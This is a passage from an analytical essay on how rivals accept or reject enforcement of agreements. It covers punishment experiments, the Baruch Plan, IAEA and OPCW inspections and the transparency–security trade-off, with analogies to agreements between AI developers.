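| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across all 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. The compliance condition in the two-developer game predicts that punishment will fail to raise contributions where the innocent are about as likely to be punished as the guilty.

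Revenge probably explains much of this antisocial punishment. Students who were punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. These correlations cannot establish causation, because the sample had only one group of students per city and few countries.

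Herrmann and colleagues suggest that such results help explain why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. The podestà was an earlier attempt to replace revenge with official punishment. Unlike the students, who punished anonymously and answered to nobody, he punished in public, had no relatives or business partners in the city to avenge, and faced auditors before he could go home.

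Their participants could not choose whether to play with punishment, so the experiment does not show whether people in Athens or Muscat would have refused it. Lo Iacono and colleagues had planned to include Abu Dhabi, Santiago and New York, but dropped all three because of the pandemic. They do cite an experiment in Turkey, with a similar design, that reproduced the main results of Gürerk and his co-authors. People may therefore come to prefer sanctions even in a country where punishment did little to increase cooperation in the 2008 experiment.

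### Equal rivals

The laboratory players all started each round with the same number of tokens, had no lead or secrets to protect, and could see exactly what the others had contributed. The stakes were also small. Participants in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. People might well accept a penalty of a few tokens but refuse one that could ruin them.

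Genoa's clans had far more at stake than the laboratory groups, but Genoa is one city, and Greif already knew what had happened there when he built his model. Its clans were also roughly equal, and in his account the podestà could do his job only while they stayed that way. Neither Genoa nor the laboratory can therefore show whether a rival with a clear lead would accept an enforcer that held everyone to the same rule. Comparing the many Italian cities that hired podestàs would be a better test, particularly if some had one clan much stronger than the rest. In Pisa, the one such city that Greif describes, the strongest clan took over the office within nine years.

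## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, whereas Genoa's clans were roughly equal when they hired an enforcer. The United States offered to give up its bombs if every country accepted an international authority over nuclear energy, backed by heavy penalties that no great power could block. The Soviet Union, the laggard in this case, refused. In the two-developer game, by contrast, the leader is harder to satisfy.

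The negotiations took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The Commission had 12 members and could only make recommendations. Only the Security Council could make binding decisions, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each had a veto there.

### An authority that would own the mines

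James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, asked a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. Acheson brought in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the board's leading scientist. The government published their work, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in March 1946.

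The simplest scheme would have left nuclear plants in national hands, banned bombs and sent inspectors to check. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains why the consultants rejected it. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share most of their production steps, so inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine onwards in every country and judge at each point what the operator intended. This would take a great many highly trained people, who would fall behind in a fast-moving science if they did no research of their own.

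The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that could make material for a weapon, and conduct research, including research on explosives. Countries could run safer activities, such as power stations, under its licence and inspection. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that no such fuel is technically possible.

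In the terms of the game, this design both raises p and lowers q. If only the Authority may run plants that make bomb material, any other such plant is a breach, whatever its owner intended. An inspector who finds one has little to interpret, like a port official who finds a tanker without its required ballast tank.

The design also dealt with the risk that a country would seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that the others would have plants of their own. A seizure would be obvious and would come well before the country had a usable bomb, so the others would have time to respond, mainly by ending their own restraint. This resembles the punishment in Fearon's model, where each state answers a breach by no longer cooperating. According to Summerscales (2026), in the Los Alamos article *The Race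 to Nonproliferation*, the report relied more on openness and shared security arrangements than on quick punishment.

The Baruch Plan was based on the belief that uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, and Summerscales thinks controlling the mines was no longer workable by then. An authority founded in 1946 might therefore have become steadily worse at detecting cheats.

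### Penalties without a veto

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch was a rich financier in his seventies who had advised presidents of both parties and was trusted by the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he thought it reduced him to a "messenger boy", and he insisted on making his own changes.

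He presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June. In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
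- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

Baruch then proposed to remove the Security Council veto for atomic violations, though he said he had no quarrel with it elsewhere. Under the UN Charter, the Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block action against itself. Baruch thought there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

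Baruch was right as a matter of logic, because a permanent member with a veto faces no risk of a lawful penalty from the Council. For the states most able to build a bomb, p is therefore zero, and no value of F can satisfy the compliance condition. But the veto also protected permanent members from wrongful penalties, and without it the Soviet Union would have had to trust the majority. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

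Baruch left the negotiators to decide the penalties, though Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan as including the possibility of atomic attack. The Authority would have had neither sovereignty nor an army, and in 1946 the United States was its only prospective member with atomic bombs. Genoa's podestà could join either clan against the other, but nobody could have lent the Authority enough force to threaten the United States.

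### Who would disarm first

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the nations had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Control would take effect in stages, and the treaty would specify how to move from one to the next. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey all the world's uranium and thorium.

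Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order, with disarmament before controls. A treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and their owner, the United States, would destroy them within three months. A committee would meanwhile study how to make sure countries complied, including by sanctions. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Wu quotes a historian of Soviet policy who thought Gromyko's proposals on the form of control were deliberately vague.

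| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Punishment | Little; relies on early warning | Fixed by treaty, with no veto | National laws; veto stays in the Council |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the Authority exists | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |

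Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other exposed partway through, like a developer that complies with safety standards while its rival races ahead. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and revealed its ore deposits while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans had then found fault with the controls, they could have stopped the process with little loss to themselves, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

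Two years later, Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, mocked the American plan in the Security Council for putting control of ore before a ban on bombs. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records his comparison, in which Chicago decides to stop the slaughter of cattle and the butchers reply that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives. He said that the danger came from the people who made and dropped bombs, and that the treaty should start by forbidding what they did. His comparison depends on slaughterhouses being easy to find, whereas the consultants wanted to control ore and factories because bombs can be hidden.

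### An abstention in the Commission and a veto in the Council

Accounts of the Soviet refusal disagree about when and where it happened, mostly because the Soviet Union refused several times.

Gromyko first rejected the plan outright in July 1946, when he said that his government could not accept its proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places this statement in a closed meeting of the Security Council on 24 July. Wu's much more detailed study places it in a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which is more likely because the plan had not yet reached the Council.

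The Commission sent its first report, based largely on the American proposals, to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten of the Commission's 12 members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The vote cannot have taken place in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place it, because the Council had only 11 members.

No member had a veto in the Commission, so the abstentions did not stop the report, but they were a warning that the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the Commission for more work. The Commission approved a second report in September, this time with the Soviet Union voting against it, and declared an impasse in its third report in May 1948.

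On 22 June 1948, the Soviet Union formally vetoed a Council resolution approving the reports. The Council then moved to forward them to the General Assembly. The Syrian chairman called this a procedural matter, to which the veto did not apply. Gromyko insisted that it was substantive, but he had promised not to hold up the vote. The resolution passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

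The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet government complained that the majority in any body without a veto would follow Washington. The votes support this, since the Soviet side lost by 10 to 0, 9 to 0 and 40 to 6. The complaint covered more than punishment, because the Commission's first report, as quoted in a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, would have given no government a veto over the control agency's work. A majority friendly to Washington could therefore also have shaped decisions about inspections, licences and where to put plants. In the game, this is fear of capture. A lopsided vote does not prove that the majority would have punished an innocent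 Soviet Union, but Stalin could not rule it out, and the penalty might have been war.

Inspection was a second obstacle, and would have been one even if the inspectors had been perfectly fair. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam, who wrote that between 1946 and 1954 it was almost impossible for foreigners to enter the Soviet Union unless they were diplomats or communists. Ulam thought the government was hiding its weakness, because the Americans might have pressed harder if they had seen how exhausted the country was by war.

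Soviet leaders did soften on inspection, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, draws on telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the offer may have risked little. Holloway cautions that the telegrams do not prove that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

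Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. This gave the Soviet Union a good alternative to accepting the plan, which some Americans badly underestimated. In 1945 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, and it took four. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, guessed twenty, and Byrnes told Baruch's team that he believed the Russians knew little about the subject. The offer might have tempted a country twenty years behind, but it would have been much less attractive to one that expected to catch up in four.

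The early start on a Soviet bomb does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal, because a government can start a weapons programme as insurance and trade it away later. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one diplomat's memory, and it gives two different reasons for refusing. No plan could have succeeded if Stalin was determined to keep a bomb whatever the United States did. But if he refused because he doubted that the United States would ever have to follow the same rule, a different order of steps might have eased that doubt.

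The order of steps explains why that doubt was reasonable. It also fits the reason the Soviet Union gave for abstaining in December 1946, which, according to a US Department of Energy history published by OSTI, was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. This is plausible, but people can say it of almost any failure afterwards. The bomb programme and the order of steps seem to have weighed most. The hostile majority and the secrecy made both worse, since the Soviet Union would have had to expose itself first, to an authority it could not outvote, while its rival kept the bomb.

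### Without the veto clause

Baruch's critics have often blamed the veto clause for the plan's failure. It was the easiest part of the plan to attack and the only American proposal that Gromyko answered directly on 19 June. Summerscales also reports that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had no such clause. But the United States never made that report its formal offer, so nobody knows whether the Soviets would have stayed interested during negotiations.

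The later talks suggest that keeping the veto would not have been enough to secure agreement. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments to the Commission's first report, but these left other questions of principle unsettled. Wu's examples include what strict control required, whether there should be one treaty or several and in what order, and whether the Authority could do research on atomic weapons.

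The clause may also have made little practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the only serious sanction was war or the threat of it, and the United States did not need the Council's permission to threaten war. A 1946 press report in We Were There's *1946* describes a later American draft under which a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence. The United States could therefore have left the Soviet veto in place and still claimed a legal basis for responding, so the veto would have protected Moscow less than it seemed to.

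The United States could probably have dropped the clause barring vetoes on punishment without losing much, and the Soviet Union would probably still have rejected the plan. That would fit the survey by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, in which formal enforcement made no difference to people's reluctance. Dropping the clause might at least have made the other disagreements easier to see, because Baruch spent much of his effort defending it.

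Changing the order of steps looks more promising. The New Zealand paper records that the Soviet side later offered to impose the ban on weapons and the controls on production at the same time. But two treaties could start on the same day and still take full effect at different times. Destroying a small stock of bombs might take three months, while Baruch had warned that the control system would need time to organise. Matching each step of inspection with a step of disarmament would have been more balanced, but it would still have required both governments to want an agreement, and there are reasons to doubt that either did.

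### How much Washington wanted an agreement

Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's description of the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The people who had written the original report declined to work under Baruch, partly so that they could oppose him in public. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up any hope of international control by the middle of 1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, and went on negotiating only for propaganda.

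Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch changed the report to make the plan look like his own, to limit the American risk if the Soviet Union broke its word, and to protect private business. None of these motives would have made the plan easier for Moscow to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

The United States was reluctant to share its knowledge even with its closest ally. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue full collaboration on atomic energy after the war, but in April 1946 Truman told the British that he would share only basic science and would not help them build plants.

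Zaidi and Dafoe, however, find every sign that the consultants believed in their plan. Baruch also had to satisfy the Senate, which confirmed him after he promised in writing to make no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. Papers Past's *Big Five's Right of Veto* shows that he told a Senate committee about the veto clause before he presented it to the Commission. A softer plan might have failed in Washington even if it had pleased Moscow. The government also had a real military worry, because it was demobilising its army quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

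Some people in the American government wanted an agreement, some would accept one only on very safe terms, and some wanted credit for offering one. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow also made its counter-proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, without expecting anyone to accept it. Fearon's argument that parties talk for appearances when they do not expect an enforceable deal fits both sides. This limits what the case can prove about the designs, since two governments that do not expect agreement will reject good designs as readily as bad ones.

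### The analogy with artificial intelligence

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They find that frightening technology and a sense of crisis can turn a radical scheme into official policy, and that hard-headed officials may support it, though such support can be tenuous and cynical. Byrnes, for example, accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. They also warn that secrecy can do harm, that governments improvise more than they plan, and that attempts at cooperation carry risks.

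Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Outsiders can verify nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than work on AI, and nuclear supplies seem easier to control without disrupting industry. Bombs had already destroyed two cities, while AI may cause no comparable disaster before governments try to regulate it. A country that can retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Most of these differences make it harder to agree on an enforcer, because cheating is harder to detect or because whoever leads in AI has more to give up.

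Other differences are more hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than the rivals of 1946 did, and that their interests were less completely opposed. They also stress that the episode is a single case that might have ended differently after one large shock, so they advise readers to learn more from how officials thought and acted than from the outcome.

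Writers in 2026 have drawn firmer advice from the Baruch Plan. Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian, who asks whether AI has reached its own September 1945 and concludes that preventing a runaway arms race requires a large international coalition acting in good faith. Good faith was missing in 1946, but the Baruch Plan does not show that it would have been enough, since even if Truman and Stalin had both been sincere, they would have had to decide which side went first.

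Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively draws the lesson that partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The history gives this some support, because governments agreed in 1957 on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that does not own the world's nuclear material. But they agreed after Stalin's death and after both sides had the bomb, so the weaker design may not explain the agreement. The weaker design also had drawbacks. Summerscales notes that under Atoms for Peace, the American programme that led to the agency, some countries received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons.

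*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. It calls the power that countries give up in arms control "largely symbolic" and recommends making it easier for them to give up. The loss would not have been largely symbolic for the Soviet Union in 1946, because the plan would have required it to hand its uranium and most important plants to foreign managers and let foreigners survey its territory while its main rival still had the bomb.

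## Weapons inspectors who can report but not punish

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the weaker body that governments established in 1957, can inspect countries but cannot impose sanctions on them. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty separates inspection from punishment in a similar way, and the 1972 biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Rivals accepted inspection for nuclear and chemical weapons, within limits, but the United States refused it for biological weapons in 2001, which suggests that rivals object to more than punishment.

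### From an inspection to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires its other members to accept safeguards. These are checks by the agency that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A breach passes through several hands before anyone can punish it:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors measure the material, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the country's accounts.
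2. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation or more access.
3. If that fails, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
4. The Board votes on whether the country is in "non-compliance", calls on it to put matters right, and reports it to the UN Security Council.
5. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

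The Board can also withdraw technical help and suspend a country's privileges, but these are small penalties for a government that wants a bomb. The agency's inspectors can embarrass a government and alert its rivals, but they cannot shut down a plant. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want AI researchers to be able to block military uses of their work, and they overstate the agency's power when they cite it as a precedent for "veto power through verification".

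Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites that Iraq had declared but did not detect its secret nuclear weapons programme. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to disarm and sent inspectors with much wider powers, and the agency's Board found it in non-compliance in July 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access beyond declared sites, but each country decides whether to sign it.

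The Board reported North Korea's violations, but the Council was slow to punish them. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council, which asked it to reconsider withdrawing. North Korea then suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003. The Board reported North Korea again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

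The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A country can therefore build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave, which gives it a better outside option than it had when it joined.

### Iran from 2006 to the end of 2026

The full sequence has worked at least once. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Board reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme, but they came back into force in 2025 after talks to restore the deal failed.

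On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, this time for not cooperating fully since 2019 over undeclared material at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The agency set out these events in a report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian outlet Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*.

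In June 2026 a Board resolution demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to its sites. Iran rejected the resolution as politicised, according to Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. About a week later they vetoed an American-backed draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining, according to Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Tabnak reports that the vote on whether the Council should meet to discuss Iran was procedural, so Russia and China could not veto it. The same rule had let the Council forward the Baruch Plan reports in 1948.

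By the end of 2026 the agency could not verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The stock was about 972 pounds (441 kilograms), enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in bombs (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). In its November report the agency did not claim that Iran had diverted any of it. That month Russia, China and Iran told the agency's Board that inspections could resume only when hostilities and threats of attack had ended (Vesti Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). In a letter to the UN on 2 December, Iran argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal had expired, so the Council had no legal basis for discussing its implementation (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*).

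Bernard Baruch had worried that permanent members would veto their own punishment. In 2026 two of them used the veto to shield Iran. Iran still suffered a heavy penalty, because Israel and the United States acted without the Council. The timing does not prove that the Board's finding prompted the attack, which must have taken much longer than a day to plan. But governments deciding whether to admit inspectors have now seen two states bomb nuclear facilities in a country that had admitted them.

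### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. In a routine inspection, a team checks whether a site matches its declaration. The American Chemical Society describes OPCW inspections as cooperative events and reports that over 5,500 took place in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014.

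A country that cheats would leave its weapons out of its declaration, so the negotiators added challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected country may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and it has no right to refuse.

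The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead when just nine of the other 39 members decline to block it. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can veto sanctions. Governments were willing to make inspection hard to block when it carried no automatic penalty.

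States also protected their secrets through rules known as managed access. The inspected country must let the team establish whether it has broken the Convention, but it may hide sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to a test for banned substances. They can also limit inspectors to a few rooms that the inspectors choose at random. If a country withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

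Managed access makes violations harder to detect, because a country can claim that a weapons store is a sensitive installation. The country also has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the border before it must let anyone inside the site, although inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. The final report must assess how well the country cooperated, so any obstruction is recorded, but obstruction is weaker evidence of a violation than nerve agent found at the site.

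### Why nobody has asked for one

No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. None had done so by 2021, and governments have since pursued their best-known accusations through other channels. The OPCW held a trial inspection in the United States in 2001 and reported on its preparations as recently as July 2025 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). But its staff cannot begin an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded members that October (OPCW, 2025). When Britain accused Russia in November 2026 of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, it asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, calling this "the necessary next step" (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

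A state that accuses another takes several risks. It must explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or another intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the weapons before they arrived. The accused may respond with its own challenge, and the Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington also avoids acting on breaches because it wants to keep the arms control process going.

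*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead they bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. An inspection might have produced better evidence about those sites, but the allies partly wanted to punish Syria, which an inspection could not do.

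Syria also shows how much a member can hide from inspectors. It joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which the OPCW accounted for. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but President Bashar al-Assad's government kept its remaining weapons secret until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

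In May 2026, with help from Syria's new government, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remained unresolved. Members have since restored Syria's rights, as Britain noted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

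Non-sovereign bodies like the OPCW depend on their members for money as well as powers. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that it was running out of cash because members, particularly the United States, had paid their dues late. She said it might have to cut core work, including in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

### When proof of innocence is dangerous

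In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why a government that is not arming might still resist inspectors, even though resisting makes it look guilty. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is not arming may also see enough to help its enemy defeat it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, country B could arm in secret, and country A could respond with an attack or an arms race. Under a deal, A makes concessions to B as long as it does not catch B arming. B keeps the deal if

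δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and p is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from avoiding conflict, which A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the weight both countries put on the next period. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

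If inspection revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation. But if inspection also improves A's prospects in a war, A may do better by attacking than by keeping its promises. B therefore needs a limit on how much the inspectors see.

Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to the two countries together. A war before B has armed gives A 50 and B 40, while a newly armed B can expect 80. Arming in secret lowers B's payoff by 1 and succeeds one time in five. Inspection reduces B's payoff from war by whatever it adds to A's, and δ is 0.99. With these invented numbers, no deal can hold if A's payoff from war rises above about 53.

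| Access to B | Chance of detection (p) | Chance needed to deter B | A's payoff from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 30% | 62% | 50 | B would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 75% | 67% | 52 | The deal holds |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 95% | 82% | 58 | No safe deal for B |

Greater access for inspectors makes A stronger in a war, so A will concede less. B then has less to lose, and deterring it requires a higher chance of detection. If B's weapons plants stood beside its most secret bases, even limited inspections might raise A's payoff to 55, and no deal would work.

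The inspectors in this model never accuse an innocent country, so q, the chance of a wrongful penalty, is zero. They also cannot punish. B is therefore reluctant only because of what the inspectors see.

Coe and Vaynman's strongest example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. At the time, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his security. Most of the obstruction happened at that office's sites and at Saddam's palaces. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether a request from inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden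 weapons and invaded in 2003.

This is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors for reasons other than guilt. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This second claim is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States also wanted Saddam gone.

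Better-designed inspections can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks it proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

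Countries can also avoid the problem by limiting weapons that outsiders can count. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces, partly because its stocks were dangerously low, but it agreed to limits on battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the first strategic arms agreement, in 1972. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom classed that agreement as shallow, and both explanations may be right.

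The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period, weapons and countries, but three settings are too few to show how often the trade-off is the main obstacle.

A neutral inspectorate should help, because it can see a country's secrets without passing them to a rival. But the country has to trust the inspectors, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gave other countries a reason for distrust. Coe and Vaynman thought the 2015 deal with Iran had avoided the worst of the problem by giving inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to military bases. The 2025 attacks on nuclear facilities make that division look less safe, although the attackers may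 not have needed inspectors to find such large plants. Iran's later demand for an end to threats before inspectors return fits both the theory and the simpler explanation that Iran has uranium to hide.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, but a member that suspects another of violating it can only consult that member or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1994 members began work on a protocol to add verification. By spring 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a complete draft.

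Under Tóth's draft, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of these facilities at random and investigated suspected breaches when a member asked. The draft borrowed managed access from the chemical treaty.

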